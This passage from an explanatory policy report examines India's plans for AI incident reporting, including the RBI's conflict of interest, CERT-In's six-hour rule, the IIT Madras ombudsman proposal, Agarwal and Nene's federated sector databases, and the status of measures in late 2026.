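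Under the guidelines, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, could run the local database for finance. The RBI also supervises banks, so a bank that reported its loan software for rejecting qualified applicants from one region would be reporting its own fault to the authority that can punish it. US aviation avoids this problem by having NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, collect the reports.

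An RBI committee recommended in August 2025 that financial regulators be tolerant of first-time or one-off AI mistakes. The guidelines mention this advice but leave enforcement to each regulator and describe the rule of law as paramount. A cautious bank lawyer would want a firmer promise of leniency before advising a client to report its mistakes.

### Existing rules on cyber incidents

India already requires organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours, under directions that CERT-In issued in 2022. New York's new law, by comparison, allows 72 hours for reporting AI incidents. The Indian directions also require organisations to keep their logs for 180 days, which would give investigators some of the evidence they need.

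These rules cover AI systems only when there is a security incident. An Indian company would have to tell CERT-In if an AI agent broke into its server, but not if its hiring software unfairly rejected women. Raju and Ravindran consider the rules insufficient because AI also causes less tangible harms to individuals and society.

Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) reports that CERT-In issued a warning about AI agents on 15 October 2026. In November it published guidelines for AI security audits, which repeat the six-hour deadline and the 180-day rule for logs, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). The guidelines sort systems into four risk tiers and don't exempt small firms with systems in the high-risk and critical tiers. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines,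 sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) points out that CERT-In didn't specify the guidelines' legal basis, when they apply or what happens to organisations that ignore them. The 2022 duty still applies to cyber incidents, but it is unclear whether the guidelines add any new duty.

### The proposal from IIT Madras

In October 2025, a month before the government published its guidelines, Raju and Ravindran of the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an engineering university, proposed a much fuller reporting system. An independent ombudsman would run the database and set deadlines for each stage. Reports would come in four ways:

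- a closed group of trusted developers, whistleblowers and the database's own staff would report first, while the procedures were still new
- companies that build or run high-risk systems would have to report incidents
- companies with less risky systems could report voluntarily
- citizens, journalists and civil society groups could report what they had experienced or seen

Software would also gather Indian cases from news, court documents and existing databases. People could report through WhatsApp and in regional languages, so someone who lost a welfare payment because of an AI error could report it even if they couldn't fill in a long English form. Analysts would check each report and rate it by factors such as the number of people affected and how fast the harm was spreading. They wouldn't reject a report just because the sender had no proof.

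Sector regulators could fine a company or order it to withdraw its system, but the government later wanted reporting without the threat of penalties. A promise not to punish a company for reporting could still allow penalties for what the company did.

As Raju and Ravindran acknowledge, the compulsory part can't start yet because India has no official classification of high-risk AI systems. Their plans for the ombudsman also raise doubts about its independence, because they would place the body that manages incidents under the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that promotes AI. They also suggest that the database could begin by collecting incidents, then monitor them and eventually become a regulator, so companies that report candidly in its early years might later regret it.

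### A separate database for each sector

*A Federated Architecture for Sector-Led AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2026) proposes a system in which each sector keeps its own database but records incidents in the same format. The design is meant to avoid *data silos*, collections of records that outsiders can't easily search or combine.

Suppose an update to a widely used AI model makes a bank's AI agent block payments and a phone company's agent disconnect customers. The financial and telecoms regulators each see only the incident in their own sector. If both record the model and its version in the same field, an analyst can search for the update and find both incidents. If one regulator stores this information in a free-text note and the other doesn't ask for it, the analyst could easily miss the connection.

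In Agarwal and Nene's design, a report from a phone company would go through five stages:

1. The telecoms department uses an existing law, such as the Telecommunications Act, to require reports of high-risk incidents. Companies can report minor ones voluntarily.
2. The company records the incident using a compulsory national format.
3. Staff follow common procedures to verify the report, find the cause and remove identifying details.
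4. A telecoms body stores the record. The RBI could do the same for finance, and the AI Safety Institute could keep a general database and combine anonymised data from all of them.
5. The institute and a technical secretariat send what they learn to the AI Governance Group, which can change policy, and to developers, who can fix their products.

The second stage depends on work by the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the telecoms department's standards body. In 2025 TEC published a draft standard that sets out the fields in each record of an AI incident database (the *schema*) and the categories for sorting the records (the *taxonomy*). The draft covers telecoms and critical digital infrastructure, and builds on earlier research by Agarwal and Nene. TEC was still finalising it in March 2026. Other sectors would need to add their own fields.

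Agarwal and Nene prefer separate databases for each sector because cars and social media dominate the existing general ones, while telecoms and energy incidents rarely appear. They are probably right about the telecoms and energy incidents, but a central database needn't have the same problem. Telecoms failures are missing mainly because few journalists write about them and nobody has to report them, and a legal duty to report could fix that for either a central database or separate ones. The better argument for separate databases is that a sector regulator understands the industry and often already has the power to demand reports.

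The third stage could also undo some of the benefits of the second. If staff remove the name of the AI model along with the name of the company, the analyst can no longer connect the bank's case to the phone company's. Agarwal and Nene don't specify which details staff should keep.

They acknowledge that their design needs capable regulators and a lot of coordination between agencies. They present the incident system as a case study that validates their broader framework, but they haven't tried the system on real reports. They sensibly suggest starting with a trial in a regulatory sandbox.

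### Weak incentives and too many regulators

Critics of voluntary reporting doubt that companies will take part. Raju and Ravindran say incidents are under-reported in existing databases partly because AI companies have no duty to report them. The government's guidelines offer rewards for adopting safeguards, but none specifically for reporting incidents. Raju and Ravindran suggest public recognition, including a leaderboard of contributors. This might motivate researchers, but few banks would want to be known for reporting AI failures.

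The government's defenders can reply that voluntary reports would show which incidents are common and serious enough to justify mandatory reporting, and that regulators can require it without a new law. In October 2026, for example, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) proposed requiring telecoms companies to report AI incidents of critical or high severity, according to EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). The defenders' argument is persuasive for telecoms and finance but weaker for hiring software, which has no obvious regulator. The AI Safety Institute's general database could accept reports about hiring software, but the institute cannot require them.

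Agarwal and Nene themselves warn that leaving AI to each sector risks fragmented policy and inconsistent standards. For example, if a phone company's AI agent leaked customers' call records, the company would have to tell CERT-In within six hours. Raju and Ravindran cite a 72-hour limit for reporting personal data leaks to the Data Protection Board. TRAI may also want a report if its proposal goes ahead, and the company could send another to the national database. The company could therefore file four reports on the same leak, perhaps with four different severity ratings.

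Agarwal and Nene propose a common format, with the AI Governance Group coordinating the regulators. The format would make the four reports easier to compare, but the company would still have to send all four, by different deadlines. The government could reduce the work by letting the company send one report to CERT-In, which would forward it to the others. CERT-In already has the shortest deadline and a working system.

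### What exists in late 2026

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| CERT-In's six-hour rule for cyber incidents | In force since 2022 |
| Guidelines for developers | Published in November 2025; voluntary |
| Three-hour limit for platforms to remove AI-generated content after an official or court order | Binding since the IT rules changed in February 2026 |
| CERT-In's AI security audit guidelines | Published in November 2026; legal force unclear |
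| Draft standard for incident records | Not yet final in March 2026 |
| Compulsory AI incident reports in telecoms | Proposed; comments were due by 27 November |
| National AI incident database | Planned for the "medium term", with no date; apparently not launched |
| General AI law | Consultation paper delayed |

The AI Safety Institute's status is less clear. In November 2025 the committee described it as recently established, but an October 2026 opinion article was titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (Hindustan Times, 2026). At least some observers evidently think the existing body is not enough. This matters for the database because Agarwal and Nene's design and parts of the government's plan both depend on the institute's expertise.

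The ministry has made more visible progress on techno-legal tools. Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026) reports the launch of a handbook for one of them, a system for sharing AI training data while protecting privacy. The committee acknowledged that this system can do little about what a model does after training.

The government has changed its mind about a general AI law. In December 2025 it told the upper house of parliament that India didn't need one at that stage. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported in September that AI agent incidents abroad had renewed the debate over binding oversight. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month, and two weeks later he said AI's risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans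 Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that he didn't explain what had prompted the change.

The ministry still hadn't published the consultation paper on 6 December, citing developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). In October Vaishnaw listed topics including deepfakes, cybersecurity and psychological harm, but The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) doesn't mention incident reporting among them. A law could settle who runs the database, who must report to it and whether a regulator may use a report against the company that sent it, but it isn't yet clear that the government intends to use the law for any of this.
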